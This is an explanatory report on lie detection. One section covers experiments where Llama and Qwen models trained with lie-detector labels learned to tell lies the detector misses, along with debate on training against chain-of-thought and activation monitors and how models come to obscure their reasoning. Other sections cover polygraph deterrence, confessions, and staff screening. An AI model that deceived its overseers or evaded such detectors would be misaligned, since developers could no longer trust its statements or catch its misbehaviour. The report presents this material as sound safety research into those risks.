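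The best evidence that lie detection can resist countermeasures comes from concealed information tests that used combined signals or the Complex Trial Protocol's first scoring rule, but agencies can't use concealed information tests for general screening. Agencies do use comparison question tests, but the Council knew of no study of these tests that measured how well countermeasures work when examiners systematically try to detect and deter them.

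Finally, a liar who tries to beat the test has to tell the questions apart, control her reactions and hide the effort from a trained examiner, and she may lose her job if the examiner notices. The Council thought that claims about how easily people can learn to do this needed scientific support. The difficulties and risks may well deter an employee who is hiding a minor lapse and has only a website to learn from, but they are much less of an obstacle to an agent whose foreign employer can supply a polygraph, an instructor and months of practice.

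## Does training with a lie detector make a model honest or evasive?

Training with a lie detector has made some models honest and taught others to tell lies that the detector misses. The outcome depends mainly on how many lies the detector catches, how much the model can try different responses during training, and how strongly training keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

Developers have a reason to train with a lie detector because ordinary training can reward lying. They train chat models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and a person who can't spot a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth. A detector can remove the reward for the lies it catches.

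### When lying pays

Suppose training gives a reward of T for the truth, U for an undetected lie and C for a caught lie, where U is the highest of the three and C the lowest. If the detector catches a share d of the model's lies, the average reward for lying is

dC + (1 − d)U

Lying and honesty pay equally well when this equals T. Solving for d gives the break-even detection rate:

d = (U − T) / (U − C)

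If the detector catches a larger share than this, honesty pays better.

The main experiment on the subject, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, sets the reward at U = 2 for an undetected lie, T = 1 for the truth and C = −1 for a detected lie. Lying and telling the truth therefore have the same average reward when the detector catches a third of lies. If it catches 80%, the average reward for lying falls to −0.4, well below that for the truth. A harsher penalty lowers the break-even rate, which would be one lie in nine with C = −7.

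Honesty can be harder to achieve than this suggests, because d is the share of the model's own lies that the detector catches, and training changes which lies the model tells. If the model comes to tell mostly lies that the detector misses, d might fall from 0.8, far above the break-even rate, to 0.1, far below it, and the average reward for lying would rise to 1.7.

Without a detector, a developer would have to pay experts to check replies. In a talk on the experiment, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) says that a detailed check of one transcript from an AI coding agent could cost thousands of dollars. Cundy and Gleave work through a case with 120,000 replies, of which a tenth are lies. Building a detector that catches 80% of lies and having experts review every alarm takes about 18,000 expert checks. The same number of random checks would cover only 15%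 of the replies. That is less than the break-even third, so lying would still earn the model more reward than honesty.

### How the experiment worked

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, in five steps.

1. They had other language models write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations. Each gives an AI assistant several facts, at least one of them sensitive, followed by a user's question and two possible replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident. The deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.
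2. They used 5% of the conversations to train a probe on the original model's activations and to set its threshold.
3. They ran the probe on the remaining conversations and simulated two kinds of labeller. If the probe flagged a lie, an expensive expert compared the two replies and usually preferred the truth. If the probe missed the lie, a cheap labeller usually preferred the lie. With the rewards above, a missed lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie beat it 12% of the time.
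4. They trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, which gave them a starting model for the last step.
5. They trained this starting model further on the preferences, using one of two methods, GRPO or DPO.

With GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the researchers first train a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to predict how good a reply is. The model in training then writes eight replies to each question, and the reward model scores them. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It also penalizes the model if it drifts too far from the starting model.

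DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model directly on existing pairs of replies, making it more likely to produce the preferred reply in each pair and less likely to produce the other. There is no reward model, and the model writes no replies of its own during training.

The detector affects training only through the labels. Neither method uses the detector's score as a reward or adjusts the model to lower it.

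The researchers counted a reply as deceptive only if it contradicted the facts in the conversation. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled the trained models' replies to new questions, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

### What the trained models did

The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were deceptive |
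|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In all three cases the detector's sensitivity was well above the break-even rate of 33%. If the models had kept telling the same kinds of lies, honesty would have been the best strategy. The GRPO model with the weaker detector instead learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

With GRPO, Cundy and Gleave found deception rates above 85% once the lie detector's sensitivity fell below roughly 70% to 75%, and nearly all of those lies got past the detector that had helped to label the training data. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

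The original Llama model already gave deceptive replies to 22% of the questions, partly because some conversations include a statement that outsiders have taken over the assistant and are forcing it to lie. DPO therefore made at best a modest improvement on the original model. By comparison, GRPO with a weak detector roughly quadrupled the rate of lying.

Many of the evasive models' lies scored below the detection threshold used in training but well above honest replies, so a tester could still catch them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Some of the replies the detector missed were vague or partly true rather than outright false, and a regulator's lie detector might also fail to flag such replies.

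### Why sensitivity matters

A more sensitive detector leaves fewer undetected lies in the training data. The experiment used 58,500 training pairs, so a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, most of which the cheap labellers prefer to the truth. A reward model can learn from these what a successful lie looks like. A detector that catches 95% of lies misses only about 2,900.

Cundy and Gleave checked this explanation with a version of the reward model that learned the exact rewards. It classified about 70% of missed lies as missed when the detector's sensitivity was about 60%, but almost none when sensitivity was close to 100%. This version learned more from the same data than the ordinary reward model, so the detector had to be more sensitive before GRPO produced an honest model.

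This explanation is incomplete, however. As the detector's sensitivity rose from 70% to 88%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised fell only from about 55% to 35%, while the trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%. The researchers doubt that the first drop is large enough to account for the second.

### Why the penalty for drifting matters

GRPO maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities for different replies differ from the starting model's.

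The penalty protects honesty only because the starting model is mostly honest. In an idealised case where training finds the best trade-off, it multiplies the odds of an undetected lie, relative to the truth, by

e^((U − T) / β)

With U = 2 and T = 1, suppose the starting model tells one undetected lie for every 999 true replies. The trained model will tell such lies about 96% of the time if β is 0.1, but only about 0.7% of the time if β is 0.5. The calculation shows how a fivefold change in the penalty can reverse the outcome, though real training is messier because the reward model only partly predicts which lies the detector would miss.

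Cundy and Gleave saw a similar effect. When the detector's sensitivity was about 70%, models trained with a weak penalty told undetected lies in about 90% of their replies, and deception fell steeply as the penalty grew. When sensitivity was about 90%, the size of the penalty made much less difference. At the weakest setting, the replies all followed an odd template, which a developer would probably notice.

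### Why the training method matters

In GRPO training, a model writes several replies to the same question, and the reward model scores each one. If a lie evades the detector and scores well, training makes similar lies more likely and can refine them over many rounds. DPO uses only one fixed pair of replies for each question, so the model has little chance to learn which lies evade the detector.

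DPO seems to teach the model roughly how often labellers prefer lies, rather than which lies escape the detector. At a detector sensitivity of 82%, labellers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs. The DPO model in the table lied in 15% of its replies.

Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. But developers may not want to follow the first two. GRPO and similar methods usually give better results than DPO, and developers of advanced reasoning models have been weakening the penalty.

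### What happens with larger models

The 2025 experiment tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. In theory, greater size could help or hurt, because larger models are easier to probe, but a larger reward model might learn how to evade the detector from fewer missed lies.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up whose researchers include Cundy and Gleave. The team tested five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They trained the models with a variant of GRPO and continuously adjusted the penalty so that every model drifted by about the same amount, because a fixed penalty lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts.

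With detectors that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of replies that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was solid for Llama when detectors caught at least 80% of lies, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, on which the researchers ran few experiments. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99%, but not at 70% or below.

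Larger size did not make evasion worse here, which removes one reason to expect the method to fail on more capable models. But the model still lied undetected in one reply out of seven, which is too often for a developer to rely on what it says. That rate is approximate because the model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

The improvement came from the starting models as well as the detector. When sensitivity was 80% or lower, larger reward models were better at scoring undetected lies above the truth, as the researchers had feared. This did not make the final models more deceptive, because the larger starting models were more honest and the penalty kept the final models close to them. If a developer's starting model were already deceptive, the same penalty would help to preserve the deception.

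### When the training data don't match

A detector is more likely to raise false alarms on replies unlike those it was trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest DolusChat replies on a Llama model and 1.9% on a Qwen model. A detector trained on MASK instead flagged 3.7% on Llama and between 43% and 67% on Qwen. For every 100,000 honest replies a developer labelled, experts would have to review 300 in the best case and 67,000 in the worst.

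Another mismatch arises when developers train a detector on text from other models and then use it on replies written by the model in training. At high sensitivities, such a detector flagged more than half of the truthful replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At this size, models trained on their own replies were also less honest than models trained on pre-written ones, whether or not the detector matched. At 70 billion parameters, honesty barely differed, but the mismatched detector still raised many false alarms. Each false alarm leads to an expert review, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

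A developer can avoid these reviews by rejecting every flagged reply automatically. An honest reply then also earns C whenever the detector wrongly flags it. If the false positive rate is f, the break-even detection rate rises to

d = (U − T + f(T − C)) / (U − C)

With the rewards used here, this threshold is (1 + 2f)/3, which is 34% if the detector flags 1% of honest replies and 67% if it flags half of them. Highly sensitive detectors still exceed it. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that automatic rejection worked about as well as expert review, even in a set of runs where the false positive rate reached about 50% at a sensitivity of 99%.

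In Cundy and Gleave's earlier experiment with automatic rejection, one of the models trained with a detector sensitivity of 95% lied much more than the others, which gives some reason for caution. They suggest that when the detector wrongly flags honest replies, the reward model may learn what besides lying triggers the detector.

Both studies used setups that are easier in some ways than practice would be. The labellers follow a formula, every comparison is between a truth and a lie, and the facts that expose each lie are in the conversation. A model with a hidden goal could tell lies that no labeller could verify, so a developer would struggle to train a detector for them or measure its sensitivity. Neither study tested models that write out their reasoning.

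### The case for keeping detectors out of training

Some researchers think that developers should not train with lie detectors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that a developer should never train a model on the technique it uses to detect the model's misbehaviour. He argues that such training teaches the model to defeat the technique, so the developer can no longer detect misbehaviour where it most needs to.

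Other studies have also found evasion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews both sides, describes an OpenAI study that trained a model with a monitor that looked for cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious there. Researchers have also shown that models can learn to evade detectors that read their activations.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out a simple model of the danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that of 100 models a developer might end up with, 70 are honest, 20 lie in ways the detector catches, and 10 lie in ways it misses. If training only rules out the 20, the chance of an honest model rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the chance of a model whose lies go undetected also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. If only undetected liars can cause a catastrophe, the training has made one more likely.

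That conclusion assumes that penalising the lies a detector catches does not affect a model's other lies. If the training made models more honest in general, some of the 10 undetected liars would become honest too, and the risk could fall.

### The case for using them

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who points out that all training uses imperfect stand-ins for the behaviour developers want, such as human ratings, which models can also learn to exploit. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internals, and thinks researchers should test which methods are safe.

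A developer who keeps the detector out of training can use it afterwards to reject dishonest models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses Bayes' theorem to compare this approach with training on the detector. As in staff screening, a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by the pass rate of honest models divided by the pass rate of dishonest models.

Suppose that ordinary training produces an honest model 20% of the time, and that a detector kept out of training passes 90% of honest models and 15% of dishonest ones. The odds of honesty after a pass are 1:4 × 6, or 3:2, so a model that passes has a 60% chance of being honest. (These numbers are invented too.)

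Now suppose the developer trains with the detector, and afterwards every model passes. The test can no longer separate honest models from dishonest ones, but the developer is still better off if training has raised the share of honest models above 60%. If the share has risen only to 40%, the developer is worse off.

The comparison also depends on how many models the developer can afford to discard. In this example only 30% of models pass the detector kept in reserve, so a developer would need more than three training runs on average to get one that passes. A company that can pay for only one large run can't keep retraining until a model passes. Repeated runs may also share the same flaw, in which case the next model is no more likely to be honest than the last.

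*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training with some detectors and reserving others for evaluation. Cundy and Gleave also recommend extra monitoring that is not used in training, to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. The reserved detector should work differently from the one used in training, since similar probes are likely to miss the same lies.

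Keeping a detector in reserve can be difficult. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors at Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal, and one of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that even training based only on a model's final answers can make its reasoning less revealing. A developer who plans to rely on a reserved detector therefore has to test whether it still works on the finished model, even if nobody meant to train against it.

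## Does the prospect of a test deter wrongdoing or draw out admissions?

People who expect a lie detector test tend to admit more than people who don't, even when the detector is fake. The evidence that expecting a test prevents wrongdoing is much weaker.

A person, unlike a model in training, can react to a test before taking it. Suppose an AI company announces yearly polygraph tests for all staff. An engineer who was thinking of selling the company's model may be deterred. A colleague who has already copied confidential files may admit it in the interview before the test. Someone who wanted a job at the company to steal from it may not apply. The company could get any of these effects without the others.

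### When a test deters

Suppose an act of wrongdoing is worth b to an employee, and failing the test brings a penalty of F. As before, s is the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. On average a guilty employee ends up with b − sF and an innocent one with −fF. The test deters her if the first amount is smaller than the second, which means

b < (s − f)F

False positives weaken deterrence because an employee can be punished even if she is innocent. If the test flags guilty and innocent employees at the same rate (s = f), an employee faces the same risk whatever she does, so no penalty will deter her.

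The table uses b = 20 and F = 100. The error rates in the last two rows come from the National Research Council's example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees.

| Test | s | f | (s − f)F | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sensitivity, few false alarms | 0.50 | 0.05 | 45 | Yes |
| Low sensitivity, few false alarms | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15 | No |
| Moderate sensitivity, many false alarms | 0.50 | 0.35 | 15 | No |
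| Council's sensitive threshold | 0.80 | 0.16 | 64 | Yes |
| Council's strict threshold | 0.20 | 0.004 | 19.6 | No, but only just |

Missing another 30% of the guilty weakens deterrence exactly as much as flagging another 30% of the innocent. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, credit Png with first showing in 1986 that wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence. Economists had long argued that harsher penalties could make up for offenders who escape. In the second row, for example, the test would deter if F rose above 133.

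Png's result assumes that people care only about average outcomes. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that if people dislike risk, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than letting the guilty escape. The difference grows if people also feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

The condition for deterrence does not depend on the base rate. A test can therefore deter even when nearly all its alarms are false, as they are at the Council's sensitive threshold, but only if the employer punishes everyone who fails.

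If the employer instead investigates those who fail, s becomes the chance that a guilty employee is eventually punished, and f the chance that an innocent one is. Suppose investigators expose half of the guilty employees who fail at the sensitive threshold and clear all the innocent ones. Then s is 0.40, f is zero, and the test still deters anyone who would gain less than 40. If investigators can rarely prove guilt, deterrence depends mostly on whether guilty employees confess.

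### Confessing to a sham machine

People can act only on what they believe s and f to be. Psychologists have studied the effect of such beliefs with a procedure called the bogus pipeline. They falsely tell subjects that a machine can read their true attitudes, then ask about those attitudes.

Roese and Jamieson's *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (1993) combined 31 studies and found that the bogus pipeline procedure reliably made people's answers less flattering to themselves. The effect was larger when researchers asked subjects to guess what the machine would show. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, a meta-analysis of smoking research by Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, found that more people said they smoked frequently when they faced a bogus pipeline than when they simply answered questions.

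The sham machine cannot detect lies, so the extra admissions must come from people's beliefs about it. This supports the National Research Council's argument that the polygraph's usefulness for deterrence and admissions comes from "beliefs about the procedure's validity, which are distinct from actual validity or accuracy".

But people risk very little by admitting to prejudice or smoking in an experiment, while an employee who admits to selling secrets may go to prison. The experiments also measure only what people say about themselves, not whether they behave better because they expect a test.

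### Compulsory tests for sexual offenders in Britain

The stakes were much higher in a British pilot that began in April 2009. In eight probation areas in the English Midlands, adults leaving prison after a sentence of at least a year for a sexual offence had to take polygraph tests as a condition of release. Examiners asked whether they were obeying their other release conditions, such as staying away from children.

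*An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) compared 332 of these offenders with 303 in seven similar areas in the north of England that did not use the test. Over 21 months, the researchers telephoned each offender's probation officer every three months. They counted disclosures that the officer considered relevant to the offender's risk, supervision or treatment.

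| | Polygraph areas | Comparison areas |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders who made at least one disclosure | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Average disclosures per offender | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Average days at risk in the community | 343 | 272 |
| Offenders returned to prison | 70 | 42 |

Offenders in the polygraph areas made more disclosures partly because they had spent longer in the community and so had more time to do things worth disclosing. Per year at risk, there were about 2.8 disclosures in the polygraph areas and 1.7 in the other areas. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for time at risk.

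Most of the disclosures in the polygraph group came during the polygraph session, and nearly two thirds of those came in the interview before the test. Gannon and colleagues take this as a sign that people disclose more when they know a test is imminent. They are probably right, but the comparison group had no equivalent interview, so the study can't separate the effect of the polygraph from the effect of an extra interview. Some offenders in the comparison group might have disclosed more without a polygraph if an official had asked them directly about each of their conditions.

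Disclosures were no more serious in the polygraph group than in the comparison group. Probation officers attributed 22 of the 70 returns to prison to the polygraph. Without those 22, the proportion returned to prison would have been almost the same in both groups (14.5% and 13.9%).

In an earlier British trial, in which offenders volunteered for the test, the odds of making at least one relevant disclosure were 14 times higher for offenders who took the polygraph, compared with about 3 times higher in the compulsory pilot. But the earlier trial was missing disclosure forms for about half of the polygraph group, and its comparison group was poorly matched. Gannon and colleagues think their own estimate, from the better-controlled pilot, is more realistic.

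Later research also finds that polygraph tests increase disclosures. Elvin, Little and colleagues, in *Why polygraph testing does not consistently lead to reduced recidivism*, describe two examples, a review of 19 studies from three countries and a large British evaluation published in 2020. However, Gannon and colleagues point out that most of the American studies had no comparison group.

### Did the tests prevent offences?

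In the British pilot, offenders failed 28.6% of first tests but a smaller share of later ones, which is one hint of deterrence. Gannon and colleagues suggest that offenders may have started to keep to their conditions, but offenders may instead have learned to pass. The failure rate could also have fallen because those who had gone back to prison did not take a second test.

A small voluntary study in 2004 tried to test deterrence more directly. Researchers told some offenders that they would take a polygraph in three months, and others only to expect a "behaviour review". Both groups then took the polygraph. Overall, 78% failed, and offenders disclosed an average of 2.45 risky behaviours each, so the warning had evidently not deterred most of them. At a second test six months later, 71% passed, but fewer than half of the original 50 participants remained, and those with the most to hide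 may have dropped out.

Elvin and colleagues found nine studies, all North American, of whether polygraph testing reduces reoffending. They concluded that the tests had not been shown to reduce sexual or overall reoffending. The study with the best-matched groups, published by McGrath and colleagues in 2007, followed two groups of 104 men in Vermont for five years.

| Outcome within five years | With polygraph tests | Without |
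|---|---|---|
| New sexual offence | 6% | 7% |
| New violent, non-sexual offence | 3% | 12% |
| Any new offence | 39% | 35% |
| Return to prison | 48% | 39% |

Only the difference in violent offences was statistically significant, and it is based on 3 men in one group and 12 in the other. The men in the first group took a test only every 22 months on average, although the usual recommendation is every six months. More frequent tests might have deterred them more.

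The most impressive result, from 1986, is probably misleading. Over two years, 31% of the 35 probationers who took polygraph tests went back to prison, compared with 74% of the 243 who did not. But the 35 had accepted the tests as an alternative to prison, so they may already have been more motivated to stay out of trouble. Only five of them had committed sexual offences.

Prevented acts are harder to measure than disclosures, partly because new sexual offences are rare in these samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 7% to 3.5%, a study would need about 630 people in each group, six times as many as in the Vermont study.

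The other problem is that a polygraph may expose offences that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Suppose that without tests, 10 out of 100 offenders would reoffend and the authorities would discover 5 of them. If testing cut the number who reoffend to 7, but the authorities discovered 5 of those 7 because of the tests, the recorded rate would still be 5%, even though testing had prevented three people from reoffending.

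A better trial began in England and Wales in July 2021. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Domestic Abuse*, the government planned to randomly assign high-risk domestic abusers in four probation regions to polygraph tests or ordinary supervision, then compare compliance, returns to prison and reoffending. Randomisation would remove most doubts about whether the groups were alike. It would not fully solve the problem of exposure, because the tests could still reveal more offences in the group that took them.

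### When people learn how well the test works

A test that deters because people overestimate it may stop deterring once they learn its limits. The National Research Council thought that a test with a "friendly" threshold, which almost everyone passes, might still deter spies, but that the effect would be much weaker if staff widely knew that nobody failed. An employer could keep staff somewhat uncertain by investigating a fair number of people, even if it eventually cleared almost all.

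Staff can also learn from their own results. An employee might think the test is equally likely to catch 90% of lies or only 20%, so her estimate of s is 0.55. If she believes f is 0.05, and b is 20 and F is 100 as before, the test at first deters her easily, because (0.55 − 0.05) × 100 = 50. Then she lies about a minor lapse and passes. Passing is eight times as likely if the test catches 20% of lies as if it catches 90%, so her estimate of s falls to about 0.28. The right-hand side of the condition falls to about 23, just above b. After a second undetected lie it falls to about 16, and the test no longer deters her from the serious act.

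There is hardly any evidence on how quickly this happens in practice. In the British pilot, disclosures fell slightly over three tests, but only 66 offenders took all three and the decline was not statistically significant. The Council was struck by the lack of scientific evidence on what produces or inhibits deterrence.

The British rules gave offenders who had broken their conditions a further reason to say less, once they understood the rules. Probation officers could not send someone back to prison for failing a test, which protected honest people from false alarms, but they could send him back for what he disclosed. An offender who failed and said nothing usually faced closer supervision and another test within three months.

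A public regulator would find it especially hard to deter wrongdoing by relying on exaggerated beliefs about its detector's accuracy. If it publishes the detector's error rates so that outsiders can check them, staff at AI companies can read them too. Deterrence would then require a large enough real difference between s and f, and a penalty that the regulator can impose. The regulator's officials would also have to avoid the overconfidence in the test that makes other people fear it.

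### False confessions

The pressure that draws out true admissions can also produce false ones. Suppose a company dismisses and prosecutes anyone it finds guilty of a leak, which does that person 100 units of harm, but treats those who confess more leniently, which does them 30. Anyone who sees more than a 30% chance of being punished after a denial can then expect less harm from confessing, even if they are innocent. An honest employee who has just failed the test, and thinks her managers trust the machine, may put that chance at 50% and confess to something she didn't do.

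Believing in the machine could make things worse for the person being tested. If the examiner asks a vague question, such as whether she has ever disclosed confidential information, a failed test may convince her that she must have done so and forgotten.

Even a low rate of false confession matters when guilt is rare. At the Council's sensitive threshold, 8 spies and 1,598 honest employees fail. If half of those spies confessed, and 1% of the honest employees also confessed to spying, there would be 4 true confessions and 16 false ones. The 1% is invented, because Iacono and Denkinger's 56 cases of people who took a polygraph and then falsely confessed show that this happens, but not how often.

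An employer should therefore treat a confession as a lead to check. An engineer who really copied files can probably say where they are, and the access logs may confirm the copying. The British pilot counted the disclosures that probation officers reported, so its totals don't show how many were true.

Many true admissions also have little security value. The Council notes that people may admit to things that are not central to the examiner's questions, and that an agency could count such an admission as either a success or a failure of the test.

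### People who never apply

The Council thought screening probably deters some applicants who would be security risks, but it based this on field reports and indirect evidence, not a measured effect.

A rough calculation suggests that a test would deter applicants with something to hide more than honest ones. Suppose failing leaves an applicant 100 units worse off than not applying, and the test flags 50% of those with something to hide and 5% of honest people. An applicant with something to hide will apply only if the job is worth at least 100 units more to her than her next best option, while an honest applicant will apply if it is worth about 5 units more.

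So the test mainly deters people with something to hide who have reasonable alternatives. A spy whose foreign employer badly wants access to the company's models may value the job at far more than 100 and apply anyway. The test also deters some honest applicants, especially those with almost equally good offers elsewhere, who may well be the ones the company most wants to hire.

If the test deters spies, a failed result is weaker evidence of spying, because a smaller share of the people tested are spies. If half of the spies in the Council's example never applied, the chance that an employee who failed at the sensitive threshold was a spy would fall from 0.5% to about 0.25%.

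## What happens when a research organisation tests its staff?

The US Department of Energy began polygraph screening at its nuclear weapons laboratories in 1999. It planned at one point to cover more than 20,000 people, but in 2006 it cut the number to between 2,000 and 2,500. The programme is the closest precedent for an AI company that wants to test its researchers, because the laboratories also hold valuable secrets and employ scientists who can judge the evidence for a test themselves. Many of those scientists objected to the polygraph, but there is much less evidence that it drove people away or weakened security in other ways.

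### The Energy Department's programme

Before 1999 the US Department of Energy used polygraphs only to investigate specific incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, last updated in 2009, traces the move to screening staff to 1998, when intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information. Also in 1998, President Clinton ordered the department to overhaul its counterintelligence and to consider polygraph screening.

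The department said it wanted screening to deter leaks and reveal them early, speed up temporary security clearances, and give employees under suspicion a quick way to resolve the matter. Using screening to speed up clearances depends on a pass being good evidence of loyalty, which it is not when spies are rare.

The plans changed repeatedly over the next seven years.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
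|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts testing staff in high-risk programmes | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes adding contractors with access to its most sensitive information | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes the programme compulsory and expands it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, says a smaller programme would be enough | 800 |
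| April 2003 | His successor, Spencer Abraham, proposes to keep the programme, which Congress had expanded again in 2000 | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Abraham's deputy recommends testing only staff with regular access to the most sensitive information | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | The department issues its final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Richardson reduced the number of staff to be tested to 800 after laboratory employees protested. *Lie Detectors and Polygraphs*, a collection of news reports and talks from the sceptics' group New Mexicans for Science and Reason, includes his 1999 estimate that 99.99% of laboratory staff were probably honest. If he was right, there would be two spies among 20,000 people tested. At the National Research Council's sensitive threshold, the test would also flag about 3,200 honest employees.

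The department had commissioned the Council's review, which found the polygraph too inaccurate to justify relying on it for screening. Abraham still proposed to keep the programme, arguing that the department used a failed test only to trigger further investigation, as the Council had advised. Both senators from New Mexico, where two of the three weapons laboratories are, criticised the decision. Five months later, Abraham's deputy recommended the first large cut to the programme.

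Under the 2006 rule, the department would test people only for what it called specific causes, such as signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power, a request from another agency, or a particular incident. Selection for a random evaluation also counted as a specific cause, so some screening continued. The department cited the Council's view that random tests probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals. The new policy also barred decisions about someone's access based solely on a polygraph result and required a video and audio recording of every examination.

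The cuts reduced the number of false alarms, but a failed test became stronger evidence only for employees the department already had some reason to suspect.

### Did testing harm the laboratories?

Resentment is the best-documented side effect. In 2000 an expert panel convened by the House intelligence committee examined security at the laboratories and found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph. Some objections were reasoned and others emotional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the panel attributed this attitude partly to scientists' preference for precise and reliable methods. The panel considered the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence, so it had little reason to exaggerate the hostility.

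It is less clear whether resentment lowered morale in general. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico said in 2001 that morale at the laboratories was declining, partly because of the polygraph policy, but he was campaigning to reduce the tests and cited no survey. The department was also tightening other security measures, which could also have lowered morale.

There is some testimony that the laboratories lost the use of skilled people, but no count of how many. Al Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories and a leading critic of the tests, told CBS News that some key technicians had refused to take them and could no longer work on nuclear weapons. He said that examiners had angered staff by asking what medication they took, after promising not to. In 2002 the columnist William Safire claimed that the department had sponsored the Council's review because it was losing scientists.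 New Mexicans for Science and Reason reproduce both claims, but neither includes a number of resignations or a comparison with laboratories that didn't test. The idea that tests put off good applicants is reasonable but remains conjecture.

The idea that a pass makes security officials less vigilant is also conjecture. The Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other safeguards. Critics of the department's programme made the same argument, and Senator Jeff Bingaman said that false confidence could be the real danger to national security. But the critics did not point to a laboratory that had dropped a particular check because someone had passed.

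Testing may also lead people to avoid recording or learning compromising facts. This is conjecture, but it follows from the fact that a lie detector tests only whether people believe what they say. Suppose a regulator asks every researcher at an AI company whether she knows of a dangerous test result that the company has not reported. A researcher who has never seen such a result can truthfully say no. Her manager therefore has a reason to share bad results with as few people as possible, and a researcher who suspects a problem has a reason not to run the experiment that would confirm it. The company could become less safe as a result, even if everyone passed the lie detector.

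A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring the company to run certain experiments and keep the results. The company could then no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and the records would be more important than the lie detector.

### Tests for leaks and criticism

Polygraphs can also help managers find employees who embarrass them. In April 2025 Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, had the bureau start polygraphing employees to find the sources of leaks to the media, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). A spokesperson said the leaks were serious because they could have damaged the bureau's security protocols.

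In July 2025 the New York Times reported that some of the questions went beyond leaks. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the FBI had asked senior employees, in interviews and polygraph tests, whether they had said anything negative about Patel. The newspaper's sources said dozens of officials had been asked to take the polygraph. Adnkronos' *N.Y. Times, FBI employees’ loyalty tested by lie detector* (2025) notes that it is not clear how many of them were asked about Patel.

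One senior official told the newspaper that he had been forced out after a test. According to The Daily Beast's *Paranoid Kash Patel Polygraphs FBI Agents in MAGA Purge*, he thought this was because he had not told Patel about his wife's gesture of support for the 2020 protests against police brutality. Nobody has confirmed his explanation. Others accused Patel of using the threat of polygraphs to stop staff from criticising or discussing his decisions.

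The tests seem to have continued. *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers* (Lyn, 2026) relays a report by the broadcaster MS NOW that Patel had ordered tests of more than two dozen people, including members of his security detail and IT staff. Patel denied this in the Senate on 12 May, saying "I don't order any polygraph tests". People familiar with the tests told the New York Times that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

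*Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, investigators had also tested roughly 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in a search for leaks to journalists. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on a 27-year career at the CIA to warn that such tests can seem more conclusive than they are.

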